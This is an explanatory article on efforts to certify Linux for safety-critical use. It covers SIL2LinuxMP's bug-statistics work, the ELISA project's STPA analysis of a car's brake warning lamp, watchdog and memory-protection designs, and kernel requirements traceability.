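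The team started from the stable updates. These contain only fixes, so the team counted each change as one bug. Team members read some of the fixes by hand and recorded each bug's cause, its severity, any effect on safety and the commit that had introduced it. For example, one fix in version 4.5.3 corrected a performance counter that had given wrong readings for 69 days. The team rated this bug minor and not safety-related.

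Scripts then extended the analysis to whole series of updates, using the "Fixes:" tag, in which a developer names the commit that introduced the bug. Between versions 4.4 and 4.4.13, 589 of the 1,643 fixes (36 percent) had the tag. To check whether the tagged fixes could represent the rest, Mc Guire fitted a line through the counts from 14 updates. Each additional tagged fix corresponded to about 2.6 additional fixes in total, and the tagged count explained 77 percent of the variation in the total. The tagged bugs may still be of a different kind from the rest. Developers tagged 83 percent of the fixes in the block storage code but only 20 percent of those in the file systems.

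The data also needed cleaning. Platschek's team found about 1,250 variant spellings of developers' names, including several joke names Torvalds had used when committing changes. Of 24,349 tags, 744 pointed to no identifiable commit. The average time from bug to fix was 641, evidently in days.

#### The trend

If a version's updates contain fewer and fewer fixes, it may be running out of bugs. Mc Guire first fitted a straight line to the number of fixes per update. For version 3.10, the line started at 76.6 and fell by 0.45 with each update, so it reached zero around update 170 and then turned negative. Mc Guire admitted that the team used this model "for some time" before noticing that it made no sense.

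Mc Guire replaced it with a Poisson regression, in which the expected number of fixes in update k is

e^(a + bk)

For version 4.4, a was 5.05 and b was −0.039, which means 156 fixes per update at the start and about 4 percent fewer with each update. The number of fixes per update also fell in four of the seven other versions, by 0.1 to 1.3 percent per update. It rose in version 3.2 and had no statistically clear trend in 3.4 and 4.1.

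Mc Guire took steady or falling numbers of fixes as a sign of a stable process, but the numbers can also fall because fewer people look for bugs in an old version. The Poisson model also fits badly because it assumes that fixes arrive independently. Version 4.4 averaged 122 fixes per update, so under the model nearly all of its updates should have had between 90 and 155. They actually had between 51 and 343, a much wider range than the trend can explain. Fixes seem to arrive in batches, so the trends are less certain than the model's statistics suggest.

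#### From all bugs to the bugs in one system

Most fixes concern code that a small system leaves out. Mc Guire took a minimal configuration for a PC with an Intel i7 processor and estimated that 8.9 percent of the fixes would have affected it. Multiplying each kernel part's share of the fixes by the share of that part's code included in the build, then adding the results, gives the same figure.

| Part of the kernel | Share of all fixes | Share of its code in the build | Product |
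|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 47.96% | 1.4% | 0.67% |
| Networking | 9.31% | 15.1% | 1.41% |
| File systems | 8.76% | 8.6% | 0.75% |
| Shared header files | 6.87% | 31.4% | 2.16% |
| x86 processor code | 4.50% | 29.8% | 1.34% |
| Core kernel | 3.89% | 37.9% | 1.47% |
| Memory management | 1.82% | 47.4% | 0.86% |
| Block storage | 0.36% | 63.6% | 0.23% |
| Sum | | | 8.89% |

These parts of the build have about 600,000 lines, more than three times Mc Guire's 2007 estimate, which excluded drivers. The calculation assumes that within each part, bugs are as common in the code the build includes as in the code it leaves out. They could be less common in the included code, because almost every Linux system runs the central code and users should find its bugs sooner, or more common, because the central code handles harder tasks. Platschek's 2017 slides outline a tool that would replace this assumption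 with a count by comparing each patch with the lines actually compiled.

At a rate of 8.9 percent, about 145 of the 1,643 fixes would have affected the system. Mc Guire also made a forecast for someone who had chosen version 4.4.13. The trend gave 103 bugs, of which 9 percent, or about 9 plus or minus 6, would affect this configuration. The fitted curve gives about 90 fixes for the next update, so the 9 seem to be the bugs that one more update would fix. The configuration must contain other faults, because if the average bug survives for 641 days, a new kernel contains many that nobody will fix for years. That average also leaves out the bugs nobody has found.

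The team had examined the severity of only 25 bugs and judged one of them potentially safety-related. Mc Guire said that 25 was too few for an estimate, and a standard 95 percent confidence interval supports this. The interval for the share of safety-related bugs runs from 0.1 to 20 percent, so the 145 bugs could include anywhere from zero to about 30 such bugs.

Mc Guire also called the estimate's assumption of a normal distribution questionable and the model for hidden bugs "very speculative". Mc Guire acknowledged that the team had not yet studied what triggers the bugs, so it could not say how often any of them would cause a failure. SIL 2 is defined by a failure rate, which a count of systematic faults does not give. For example, a kernel with one fault that stops the lamp checker every week is worse than a kernel with a hundred faults that need hardware the car does not have.

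The team also examined how much of the kernel a bug affects. The number of files changed in an update was close to the number of fixes, so a typical fix changes one file. Mc Guire took this as evidence that the interfaces between parts of the kernel are effective, which makes a fix easier to assess, but noted that it does not limit how severe the bug is.

#### Later attempts at a failure rate

Allende, Mc Guire and colleagues returned to the problem in 2021 with a Linux-based emergency braking system (summarised in Sherwood, *State of the art for "safe Linux"*, 2024). They recorded which paths the program took through the code in many runs and used Good-Turing estimation to calculate how likely a run was to take a path that no test had covered. In its basic form, the estimate is the number of paths seen exactly once divided by the number of runs. If 3 paths occur only once in 10,000 runs,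 the chance that the next run takes a new path is about 3 in 10,000.

For the braking system they calculated a probability of software-related failure of 1.42 × 10⁻⁴, but they could not say whether this was acceptable because the standards give no reference value for software. The method also depends on test runs that resemble real use. Chen and colleagues found in 2023 that system load and file system change how much the kernel's paths vary, so results from a lightly loaded test computer may not apply to a busy one in a car. The question is still open, and ELISA lists a talk on quantifying GNU/Linux failure rates in a conference programme for 7 December 2026.

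### The end without a certificate

In July 2016 Mc Guire reported that TÜV Rheinland was reviewing the adjusted process and that the adjustments looked feasible. The project missed its mid-2017 target date. In 2018 Platschek, Mc Guire and Bulwahn published a paper on the lessons of three years of SIL2LinuxMP. In it they described certification as "in reach", according to Sherwood, but the project ended without certification.

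In a retrospective of October 2018, Bulwahn listed among the project's successes a defined plan and a route to compliance, which the participants and a safety authority had reviewed. Reviewing a plan is much less than accepting the evidence, but no assessor is on record as having done more. Bulwahn also praised the eight three-day workshops, where participants worked out how to interpret IEC 61508 for existing software. In *Linux Safety Verification* (2018), Bulwahn added that the project had matched the kernel community's existing tests and checks to the standard's objectives.

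Most of the failures Bulwahn listed were organisational. OSADL had run SIL2LinuxMP as a research project, and the members had underestimated how hard it is to collaborate on functional safety, a field Bulwahn called "difficult & mind-bending". They had no suitable hardware that everyone could use and no hardware documentation they could share. Companies that took little part found the results hard to use, although the project's main product was meant to be a reusable package.

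By December 2018 the goal had also changed. Bulwahn, Mc Guire and Stewart wrote in *Past and Future* that the successor initiative "will NOT deliver a pre-certified Linux". It would give companies an accepted approach to follow, and each would remain responsible for its own system. Ladkin had similarly argued on a mailing list a month earlier that, under IEC 61508, how far one can rely on software depends on the task it performs in a specific system, so a general certificate for an operating system means little. He was replying to someone who asked why anyone should bother with Linux when commercial systems already had "full" certification, and his point applies to their certificates too.

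None of these accounts gives a technical reason for the outcome. When a safety engineer asked in 2024 why the project had failed, Sherwood, who works at Codethink, answered, "I have some understanding of why, but it is not my story to tell." In the Linux Foundation's 2019 announcement of ELISA, OSADL's general manager Carsten Emde said that SIL2LinuxMP had "laid some groundwork" and that ELISA would continue some of it. Bulwahn, by then at Elektrobit, gave a talk in 2024 on the lessons after eight years. ELISA's announcement of the talk, *Certifying Linux* (2024), notes more experts and more commercial attention but calls the work "still a challenging activity". Route 3S remains in use, and Ahmann (2026), in *OSS for Safety Critical Systems*, lists it among the ways projects pursue certification.

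### What a good process can show

*OHA-Beispiel*, a worked hazard analysis of a communication bus in a car, states that testing can show a failure probability no lower than about 10⁻⁵ per hour, while the component may need 10⁻⁹ or less. A strict process is supposed to bridge this gap, but IEC 61508 does not show how to calculate a failure rate from a list of methods.

The connection is also hard to test, because nobody can check whether a process achieves a rate of 10⁻⁹ if that rate can't be measured. At SIL 1 and SIL 2, it should be possible to compare the failure records of compliant and non-compliant software in similar use, because a large fleet can collect the necessary hours in a few weeks. Sherwood's review set off a debate among safety engineers in August 2024, but neither side cited such a comparison, so both argued mostly from experience.

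Daniels (2024), replying to *State of the art for "safe Linux"*, asked why Linux could not simply comply, calling the requirements for the lower levels "not very onerous". Daniels, who runs a software safety consultancy, saw no way to measure confidence in an operating system statistically. Daniels also argued that if Linux is as complicated as its supporters say, it needs more verification. In a later message in the thread, Daniels cited an open-source firmware with 381,512 lines of code and 5,291 lines of tests, and doubted that many open-source projects test enough even for SIL 1.

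Sherwood replied that kernel developers had reached their goals without the standards and mostly never needed to think about them. Each Linux release is tested extensively, but the developers see little value in measuring code coverage with unit tests. On a multicore processor the timing between programs varies from run to run, so even complete coverage leaves most of the possible behaviour untested.

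Sherwood is right about coverage, and that is a reason to add other evidence. But coverage is still useful, because a line that no test has run may contain a mistake that a single test would reveal. Some of the support on both sides was thin. Daniels's firmware example is weak evidence about Linux, which has far more users and testers. Sherwood mentioned delivering critical code that worked for years without having been unit tested, but those programs had only a few thousand lines.

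#### Averages and single paths

SIL2LinuxMP measured the kernel process across thousands of patches, but a safety function depends on specific patches. When the lamp checker wakes up, the processor runs timer code, the scheduler and later the display driver. Suppose 1 percent of all patches are merged without proper review, which would be an excellent average. If the code that the lamp checker relies on depends on 200 patches, the chance that at least one of them was not properly reviewed is still 87 percent.

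The weak patches are also unlikely to be spread evenly. Thousands of companies depend on the scheduler, but perhaps only one chip maker and a few customers can test a given display driver. *Measuring Code Review in the Linux Kernel* (Bulwahn and Erdamar, 2021) found large differences between the kernel's mailing lists. Maintainers wrote 26 percent of the patches on the list for the KVM virtualisation software and none on 30 other lists. These figures suggest that the kernel has no single process to assess, though they don't directly measure how good the reviews are.

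Platschek's data offered a partial answer. If the history shows which patches in a configuration had little review, an integrator can review those again and leave the rest. Using the process data to find where more work is needed is more modest than using it as a general proof of quality, and more convincing. After the project, Ramsauer, Bulwahn and colleagues (2019) continued in this direction in *The List is Our Process!*, aiming to formalise and assess the kernel's development process.

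#### No process evidence, no compliance

Some engineers reject the equivalence argument. Pitchford (2021), in *Linux and critical applications*, argues that a system cannot comply unless its maker has evidence that the operating system meets the same standard as the application. Pitchford recommends developing a prototype on Linux, using only POSIX calls, and then moving it to a certified operating system. Pitchford's employer, LDRA, sells testing and traceability tools, so it has an interest in strict compliance. Pitchford also claims that bug fixes in open-source projects bypass formal change control because anyone can make them. This is misleading for Linux, where anyone can propose a fix but a maintainer has to accept it.

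Ladkin's version is harder to answer. In a 2025 mailing list message, *Baseline Safety Assessment for a Linux-based OS to SIL 3 /ASIL D*, he points out that an assessor will ask for evidence that the team followed the development process, along with more than 50 documents that the software part of IEC 61508 requires. These requirements also apply to an operating system if it is part of the software.

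A defender of SIL2LinuxMP can correctly reply that the standard's route 3S exists for software whose developers did not follow that process, so its absence does not by itself rule Linux out. However, the company still has to write most of the documentation.

Two members of the core team have since moved away from trying to show that Linux is good enough. Mc Guire and Kreidl (2025), in *HD3*, write that the goal is "using complex elements safely" rather than making them safe. Their method starts from the purpose of a device, such as measuring faecal contamination of water within 15 minutes. The team looks for hazards in that purpose, removes as many as it can by changing the design, and only then selects components such as an operating system. Linux then has to support fewer and simpler safety functions. Mc Guire and Kreidl describe the method as experimental and do not yet know whether it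 works. They plan to try it next on a system of medium complexity, such as a lane assistant.

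## The ELISA project from 2019 and the analysis of whole systems

The Linux Foundation, a non-profit organisation that hosts open-source projects, launched ELISA on 21 February 2019 as the successor to SIL2LinuxMP. The founding members were the chip designer Arm, BMW Car IT, KUKA, the Linux company Linutronix and Toyota. They wanted shared tools and processes that companies could use to build and certify their own Linux-based systems for cars, medical devices, factories and robots. Stewart, who works at the foundation, said at the launch that earlier attempts had lacked the critical mass to establish a widely accepted method.

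### Members and working groups

The membership grew quickly. *ELISA Project Momentum Continues* (Yu, 2020) reports that nine organisations had joined by June 2020, including Elektrobit, Suzuki, Wind River, and Intel with its subsidiary Mobileye. The ELISA Project (2022) announced Boeing as a premier member and leader of a new aerospace group. ELISA reported that NVIDIA joined Boeing and Red Hat in that top tier in February 2026. General members include Bosch, Canonical, Codethink, Honda, Huawei and Nissan. The membership list in the Linux Foundation's *Honda and KernelCI join the ELISA Project* includes only two of the five founders, Arm and Linutronix.

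*Elements towards functional safety use cases with Linux in Automotive* (Ahmann, 2022) explains how the working groups relate to each other. The automotive, medical and aerospace groups each analyse an example product to find out what it needs from Linux. The Safety Architecture group then identifies and analyses the kernel parts involved, and the Linux Features group studies individual kernel mechanisms. The Open Source Engineering Process group works on methods, the Tools group on code analysis, and the Systems group on a reference system that combines Linux with other software. A railway group followed in 2026.

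Participants are volunteers, even when their employers are members. Ahmann recalls in *We invite you to get your hands dirty* (2021) that the early workshops attracted many people from the car industry but few who would take on tasks. Carmakers' designs and datasheets were also confidential. The automotive group, which formed a little over a year after the launch, therefore based its work on a simulated instrument cluster that anyone could download and run.

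### Why ELISA will not supply a "safe Linux"

Khan (2021), who then chaired ELISA's technical steering committee, wrote in the white paper *Advancing Open Source Safety-Critical Systems* that ELISA cannot make a company's system safe, ensure that the company applies the methods properly, or relieve it of its legal responsibilities. ELISA also cannot maintain a separate kernel for safety uses because, as Bulwahn had said during SIL2LinuxMP, such a kernel would miss the continuous improvement of the public one. Khan added that ELISA does not qualify products because it does not know their details.

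Those details matter because the same kernel can play very different roles in safety. In one instrument cluster, a separate chip might read the pixels on their way to the display and blank the screen if the brake warning lamp is missing. The driver would then notice a fault even if Linux crashed or drew the display incorrectly. In another cluster, a program running on Linux might do the checking. If the kernel ran that program too late or overwrote its memory, the lamp could stay dark without anyone noticing. Only the second cluster would need safety requirements for the kernel's scheduler and memory management.

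The analysis has to start with the system. *ELISA Safety Analysis Approach* (Albertella, 2023) first describes the system context, which can be a real design or a class of designs, and then the outcomes the system must avoid. The analyst assigns safety responsibilities to Linux and the other components only after these steps. In ISO 26262 terms, this produces the assumptions of use for Linux as a Safety Element out of Context.

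*Agree and document overall engineering approach to safety for Linux*, a planning document on GitHub by the user reiterative, also proposes that ELISA make claims about a system that includes Linux and avoid claims about Linux as a component. It suggests starting with systems where other components carry most of the safety requirements, where something else can detect and handle a failure of Linux, or where three computers vote and two must agree.

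Voting between identical computers may not protect against systematic faults, however, because every copy contains the same ones. A malformed message that crashes one computer may crash all of them. In the 2026 talk *Safety critical OSS project insights*, Ahmann argued that four Linux computers running in parallel are very unlikely to crash at the same moment. This is plausible for faults that depend on rare timing, which differs from one machine to the next.

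### An agreement that nobody can sign

A carmaker that knows what it needs from Linux must still decide who does the safety work. With an ordinary supplier, the development interface agreement lists each party's activities, the evidence to review and the documents to exchange, but nobody can sign one on behalf of the kernel community.

Bulwahn proposed the unsigned "Pseudo-DIA" to the ELISA working group that was documenting the kernel's development process, and John MacGregor collected and developed the idea in discussion papers. Bulwahn started from what the community offers its users in practice. Torvalds asks people to test every release candidate, and if they report a clear regression, the developers usually fix or remove the change that caused it. After the final release, most developers have moved on to the next version, so a carmaker that tests only finished releases misses the period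 when its reports have the most effect.

The Pseudo-DIA would contain evidence that each party does its tasks, whereas a normal agreement records that each party accepts them. Anyone could write the document, even someone from neither party. The user would then monitor whether the community still worked as described, and could show the records to an assessor.

Bulwahn's example was the competence requirement, for which a carmaker could use patch histories, as Platschek had suggested. If the history did not show that a subsystem's reviewers had long experience with it, the carmaker would have to do its own code review. Bulwahn stressed that the user must always either assess the community's activity or perform that activity itself.

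MacGregor questioned whether an agreement was missing. Companies normally select, configure and test an existing operating system rather than commission one. The clause on development interface agreements covers commissioned work, so existing software falls under clause 12 of part 8. An agreement makes sense when a carmaker commissions something new, such as a driver. MacGregor also thought the division into users and developers was too simple, since many kernel developers work for companies that build Linux products. These "user-developers" could form a third group, with a Pseudo-DIA between it and each of the other two.

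MacGregor's reading of the standard removes the formal problem, but it leads back to a clause that suits small components and not a kernel. The Pseudo-DIA is most useful as a list of the carmaker's own tasks. It cannot fully replace a signed agreement, which lets a customer insist that a supplier fix a fault by a certain date, because monitoring the kernel community only shows whether someone has fixed the fault.

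### How STPA works

ELISA chose System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to divide the duties among the parts of a system. Nancy Leveson of MIT developed this hazard analysis on the premise that accidents can happen even when no component has failed, for example when two components each work as specified but are dangerous together. In *STPA Introduction*, Thomas (2020) lists software errors, flawed assumptions, missing requirements and human confusion among the causes STPA can uncover.

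STPA has four steps:

1. **Define the purpose.** The analyst names the losses to prevent, such as injury, and draws the system boundary. The analyst then lists the hazards. The Eclipse Foundation, quoting the STPA handbook, defines a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions in its environment.
2. **Model the control structure.** A diagram shows each controller, the control actions it can take and the feedback it receives. A controller can be a person, a program or a device.
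3. **Identify unsafe control actions.** For every control action, the analyst asks when it would be hazardous to omit it, to take it, to take it too early, too late or in the wrong order, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long. The description must include the context, because blanking a screen may be right in one situation and dangerous in another.
4. **Identify loss scenarios.** The analyst looks for reasons why a controller might take the unsafe action, such as outdated feedback, and reasons why a correct action might have no effect.

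The analyst can also reverse each unsafe control action to get a safety requirement. The questions in step 3 of STPA resemble the guidewords that Pierce applied to operating system functions, but they cover decisions anywhere in the system.

STPA works best when one team can see the whole system. Nouri, Berger and Törner (2024), two of them from Volvo Cars, found in their interview study *On STPA for Distributed Development of Safe Autonomous Driving* that the method's prerequisites do not fully hold in the car industry, where carmakers and suppliers divide the development. Linux adds another party, its developers, who do not take part in the analysis.

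### The warning lamp

Suzuki and Automotive Grade Linux, another Linux Foundation project, suggested the telltale example. Ahmann (2022) explains in *Automotive WG Update* that it was chosen because telltales need no complicated sensors, typically have ASIL A or B, and allow generous deadlines, since drivers react more slowly than displays. The group hoped to move on to parking and eventually to autonomous driving.

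For the brake warning lamp, the loss is a death or injury, and the hazard is that the driver gets no warning while the brake controller reports a fault. Albertella draws the system boundary around the computer that runs Linux and produces the cluster display. Albertella's group started with a check engine light, which is less critical than a brake lamp but works the same way. The group postponed the question of whether the display panel works, according to the scope text by reiterative (2023).

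The control structure has two paths. On the forward path, a program called the dashboard manager receives the fault message and adds the lamp to the picture. The renderer then writes the pixels to the frame buffer, the memory that supplies the display. On the backward path, the system reads the displayed pixels back into a second buffer, and the checking control compares the lamp area with what it should contain. The checking control and a program called the safety manager form the safety mechanism. Ahmann reduces the task to checking one region of memory against another within a specified time.

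This design keeps the large and complicated graphics software out of most of the safety argument, because the comparison should reveal any drawing error. It also covers more of the path to the screen than safe drawing alone. In the 2026 talk, Ahmann criticised a commercial product, the Qt Safe Renderer, because its protection ends at the frame buffer, so a carmaker must still check what reaches the screen. Elektrobit's proposal to render telltales safely on Linux raises the same question of whether the correct image reaches the screen.

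Step 3 requires deciding which program does what. Suppose the safety manager blanks the screen when the comparison fails, and otherwise keeps signalling to an external watchdog that all is well. An analyst might then list these unsafe control actions.

| Unsafe control action | Possible cause | Possible countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| The safety manager does not blank the screen although the lamp is missing | The checking control compares an old picture that still shows the lamp | Draw a changing counter into each picture and check it too |
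| The safety manager blanks the screen too late | A driver keeps the processor busy, so the check does not run | An external watchdog blanks the screen |
| The safety manager signals to the watchdog although no check has taken place | A separate thread sends the signal and continues after the checking control has stopped | Calculate the signal from the result of the latest check |
| The safety manager restores the picture before the lamp is back | The program has restarted and lost the record of the error | Require a successful check before switching the screen on |

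The old picture in the first row is a realistic danger because, as Ahmann notes, the drawing software and the two buffers may run at different rates.

A fault can also go undetected when the comparison works correctly. If the brake controller's message never reaches the dashboard manager, the renderer draws no lamp. The picture still matches the checking control's input, so the safety manager reports no error. Albertella noted that the dashboard manager may be safety-relevant because it supplies that input. A designer could instead send the brake message to the checking control separately, with a counter that reveals missing messages.

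#### What Linux still has to do

Nearly every step uses the kernel. Network code delivers the brake message, and the graphics driver manages the buffers. Timers and the scheduler start the check on time, and memory management protects the check's data from other programs. The program also reaches the watchdog through the kernel. According to the documentation of CentOS, a Linux distribution, a program opens `/dev/watchdog0`, which starts the countdown with a default timeout, and then sets its own timeout with the system call `ioctl`. These calls go through the virtual file system, a kernel layer that gives programs a common way to use files and devices, and then to the watchdog driver.

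With an external watchdog, Linux does not have to detect its own hangs and delays. The version ELISA recommends sends a challenge that the software must answer correctly and in time, so a program stuck in a loop cannot satisfy it by repeating the same signal. With a timeout of one second, the watchdog would blank the screen at most about a second after the last correct answer. However, if Linux sets the timeout, a kernel error could change it from one second to sixty and remove most of the protection. A watchdog with a fixed timeout would avoid this.

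The watchdog also can't detect whether the comparison used the right data. If a faulty driver overwrites the reference picture of the lamp, the check may still run on time and answer every question. The designer has to show that the kernel will not overwrite the picture, add a checksum to detect the change, or move the comparison to hardware outside Linux. For hardware faults, ELISA's analysis relies on separate detection mechanisms.

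A good cluster should almost never need the watchdog. Ahmann's presentation assumes a design in which the watchdog never triggers the safe state, and requires Linux to be reliable, robust and stable, but does not count these as safety properties. No carmaker could sell a cluster that often went blank, even though it could still meet its safety goal.

The analysis can also guide testing. *Safety Analysis Approach* (Albertella, 2023) presents a process from Codethink called RAFIA (risk analysis, fault injection and automation). Engineers derive test cases from the unsafe control actions and loss scenarios, then deliberately break the software to confirm that the tests and safety mechanisms detect the faults. For the lamp, they might stop the checking control or freeze the second buffer and see whether the screen goes blank. The process also includes long runs under heavy load to look for faults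 that nobody thought of.

### From the cluster into the kernel

The Safety Architecture group had difficulty continuing the analysis inside the kernel. Paoloni (2024), in *Safety Architecture Working Group update*, reports that the kernel had no control structure to analyse, because nobody had documented its architecture. The group wrote a tool, ks-nav, that works out from the compiled kernel which subsystems call which others. The tool produced a network of calls, whereas STPA expects a hierarchy. STPA also requires analysts to list all control actions before looking for unsafe ones, which is impractical with thousands of internal interfaces. The group instead completed all the steps for one subsystem at a time, starting with the virtual file system, but had to change STPA so much that it abandoned the method.

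The group switched to a form of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which experts list the ways each component can fail and trace the consequences. Paoloni (2025) concludes in *Safety Architecture Working Group* that STPA suits whole systems and FMEA suits software components. Both methods need a full description of the kernel before anyone can claim the analysis is complete. The group has since turned to writing requirements and tests for individual kernel functions.

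Some unsafe control actions inside the kernel also had no obvious remedy, Paoloni told the process group in May 2023 (Albertella, 2023, *Minutes 18 05 2023*). Memory corruption is the most important example. On common processors, the kernel maps practically all physical memory for its own use. The page *spatial kernel userspace* in ELISA's repository explains that when the kernel accesses memory through this map, the protections in a program's own memory map do not apply. A stray write from a sound driver could therefore corrupt the checking control's data even if that data is read-only for every program in the car.

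In the ELISA Project's *Minutes 21 Sep 2023*, Igor Stoppa of NVIDIA asked how STPA could help with this problem. Albertella answered that the aim was to state clearly what such a fault could do in a given safety use. A system designer can then add a checksum or a second computer, but the analysis does not make the corruption less likely.

A month later, Stoppa (2023) presented a more sceptical approach to ELISA. *A Systematic Approach to Using the Linux Kernel in a Safety Scenario* offers only a way to expose and rank hidden safety problems. It does not make Linux safer or argue that it is safe. In 2025 Stoppa added that any safety analysis of Linux must rest on a detailed understanding of the code, which may be a reason to avoid the kernel's more complex features. Albertella's analysis also needs this understanding once it gives Linux a duty that no other element checks.

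ELISA members have looked for ways to contain the problem inside the kernel. Paoloni's group designed a small monitor that checks whether the kernel sets and resets the watchdog correctly. The monitor and the code that handles its alarms would have to meet ASIL B, while the virtual file system and the watchdog driver would need only ordinary quality management (QM). But this division requires freedom from interference, and the monitor shares memory with the code it checks. In June 2026 Stoppa described a different design, by NVIDIA, which the ELISA Project summarised after its London workshop. It gives threads or even single functions either an ASIL or a QM privilege level, and a modified compiler inserts the code that switches between them. This should protect selected data without requiring the whole memory manager to be qualified. A hardware watchdog remains as the last resort.

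### "Safe Linux" and "safety Linux"

By 2025 companies were advertising Linux products with similar words for quite different claims. Ahmann and Albertella led a session on this at ELISA's workshop in Lund, which Volvo Cars hosted from 7 to 9 May, according to a recap by the ELISA Project (2025). The slides, published by the ELISA Project (2025), separate two meanings:

- **Safe Linux** supports a safety application, but other parts of the system carry the safety argument. Linux itself might meet only QM.
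- **Safety Linux** has safety requirements of its own and must undergo an assessment against a level such as ASIL B.

The slides also show three typical architectures. In the first, Linux itself has to meet safety requirements, backed by an external watchdog. In the second, a small real-time operating system on a separate microcontroller monitors an ordinary Linux system. In the third, the monitoring is done by a hypervisor, a layer of software that runs several operating systems on one processor.

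In the 2026 talk, Ahmann compared the trade-offs of the three designs. The separate microcontroller gives more independence but needs additional hardware and software. A hypervisor can control memory and restart a failed system, but it has to support the chosen chip. Giving the duties to Linux makes these parts unnecessary but requires much more work on the safety argument. All three designs normally include a watchdog.

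For the brake lamp, the choice between safe Linux and safety Linux depends on where the comparison runs. If a separate chip does it, safe Linux is enough. In ELISA's example, the checking control runs on Linux, and the kernel could corrupt its data without alerting the watchdog. Even if reliability is called a non-safety property, this example therefore needs safety Linux by the Lund definitions, unless the designer adds protection against corruption.

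Codethink's *Rethinking safety culture* reports that Albertella also said at Lund that the idea of a "safe" Linux is misleading, since safety can be understood only for a system. The same applies to "safety Linux", because its certificate still depends on its assumptions of use.

The planning document on GitHub starts with systems that delegate most safety responsibilities to components other than Linux, which is in some tension with ELISA's own ambition. In a retrospective for Codethink on the project's first five years, Albertella wrote that ELISA should find a way to use Linux that does not simply delegate all of these responsibilities. Starting this way is sensible because a designer can move duties to Linux one at a time while the watchdog stays in place. But the early cases mainly test the surrounding system, and the arguments about Linux get harder with every duty it takes on.

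### Methods without a certified product

Almost eight years after its launch, ELISA has certified nothing, and newcomers still ask when they can have a safe Linux. Albertella acknowledged in the retrospective that many outsiders, and even a few early participants, had expected the project to fail. Albertella wrote that the pace could be frustrating and that the project had no permanent team of engineers to assign to a problem. It could instead offer a community in which people compare problems and solutions.

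ELISA's main defence is that certification was never its job. This answers the demand for a certificate well, because only the company that builds a product knows what Linux must do in it. Elektrobit, Red Hat and Codethink, all ELISA members, have taken their own Linux products to assessors. Their work fits the division of labour that ELISA proposed, but it does not prove that ELISA's methods were decisive.

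The defence is weaker for the warning lamp. In May 2021, Khan's white paper listed starting the lamp's safety analysis among the current tasks. Ahmann presented a control structure in September 2022, but the process group was defining the scope again in June 2023. In January 2024, *Automotive WG Update* (Ahmann, 2024) noted under the heading "Challenges & Fails" that the group needed something other than telltales. The plan for that year was to find a carmaker or large supplier that would bring a new example. The shortage of people who could commit time explains the delay better than the industry's secrecy does. Ahmann described the car industry as very conservative and protective of its intellectual property, which explains why companies did not share their designs, but ELISA had chosen a public simulation to avoid this obstacle. Even without certifying anything, a complete analysis of the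 lamp, down to the kernel functions and tests, would have shown integrators how much work the method requires.

At the London workshop in June 2026, the project leaders described a change from making the case for Linux to producing material that others can use to make their own. They also agreed that "proven in use" is not a valid safety claim for Linux. The planned material includes kernel requirements, checklists for assessors and a public demonstration for railways.

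One result is SafetyGuard, software that supervises applications on Linux. *SafetyGuard* (Duraisamy and Ahmann, 2026) describes it as work in progress. Each application sends regular heartbeat signals through its own message queue in shared memory, and SafetyGuard can restart an application that stops. The first phase covers these signals and memory use; logging and developer tools are to follow. SafetyGuard depends on the kernel, so a cluster that used it would still need an external watchdog.

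## Requirements, traceability and tests for kernel code, 2021 to 2026

When ELISA's Safety Architecture group tried to analyse the kernel, it found that nobody had written down what most kernel functions are supposed to do. Testers have the same problem. Suppose a timer is 4 milliseconds late in waking the program that checks the brake warning lamp. A tester may be able to find the cause in the source code, but can't tell from it whether the delay is a bug, because the code doesn't specify when the program should have woken.

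In May 2025, after Red Hat announced an assessment of its in-vehicle Linux, Derek Jones argued on the blog Shape of Code against treating source code as the specification, as open-source developers often do. He wrote that code specifies what a program does, which is different from what it is supposed to do. If testers take their expected results from the code, a faulty function will pass its tests.

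Jones then looked at possible substitutes. The Linux Standard Base helps applications run on different distributions but does not specify the kernel. POSIX specifies system calls, and Linux follows it closely apart from some known incompatibilities. Red Hat used the manual pages, which describe each call in a regular structure. Jones had never seen anyone use them formally before, but thought that someone with kernel experience could probably extract meaningful requirements from them.

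Manual pages can be too vague to test against. According to *mem(4)*, the page for a device file that gives access to physical memory, a reference to a nonexistent address causes an error. A tester also needs to know which error, and whether any data may be returned before it. POSIX and the system call pages describe only the kernel's external interface, so they don't cover the internal functions of the scheduler or the memory manager.

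Even at that edge the work is large. Jones assumed about 2,000 functions and 10,000 named options, each with one test of correct use and one of incorrect use:

(2,000 + 10,000) × 2 = 24,000 test files

Combinations of options would multiply the number of tests by at least ten, but a small kernel configuration would reduce it. Jones called the estimate "hand-wavy".

### A requirement beside the function

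In 2024 Gabriele Paoloni of Red Hat, Chuck Wolber of Boeing and Kate Stewart of the Linux Foundation proposed using the kernel source to fill the gap. They discussed the idea with maintainers at that year's Linux Plumbers Conference, a meeting of kernel developers. Their paper *Defining Linux Kernel Requirements and Test Specifications out of the Kernel Tree* (2026) reports that the maintainers who took part agreed that low-level requirements matter. The maintainers wanted the meaning of each requirement next to the code and the formal bookkeeping in separate "sidecar" files.

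Wolber, Paoloni and Stewart presented a first template in *Documenting Design* at a NASA workshop in December 2024. They define a requirement as a "testable expectation" and a bug as a violation of expectations. They took from DO-178C, the aviation software standard, the idea that a low-level requirement should be precise enough for a programmer to write the code from it without further information. They exclude most "shall not" statements because no test can prove that something never happens.

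This exclusion makes sense for testing, but a mixed-criticality system most needs freedom from interference, which is largely a set of "shall not" requirements. For example, a sound driver must not overwrite the lamp checker's memory. A carmaker would need other evidence for these requirements.

The main fields of the template, in the version from late 2025, are as follows.

| Field | Content | Location | Can change |
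|---|---|---|---|
| SPDX-Req-ID | Permanent identifier | Source and sidecar | No |
| SPDX-Req-Text | The requirement in words | Source | Yes |
| SPDX-Req-HKey | Fingerprint of the current text and code | Sidecar | Yes |
| SPDX-Req-Child | Links to more detailed requirements | Sidecar | Yes |
| SPDX-Req-Sys | The subsystem | Sidecar | Yes |

*Introducing SW Requirements in the Linux kernel development process* (Paoloni, Stewart and Wolber, 2025) describes a script that gives each requirement a permanent identifier and detects later changes. The script joins the project name, the file path, the filled-in template and the code it applies to, then computes a hash, a short string that changes if any character of the input changes. The first hash becomes the permanent identifier. After each later change, the script computes a new hash and compares it with the stored one. If they differ, somebody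 must review the requirement against the code.

In slides from the Linux Plumbers Conference, the tracing function `trace_set_clr_event` has an identifier beginning with 080fa9a6, a current hash beginning with f8f29e79, and a link to a parent requirement. StrictDoc, an open-source requirements tool, generates the identifier and hash and turns the comments and sidecar files into a document with links.

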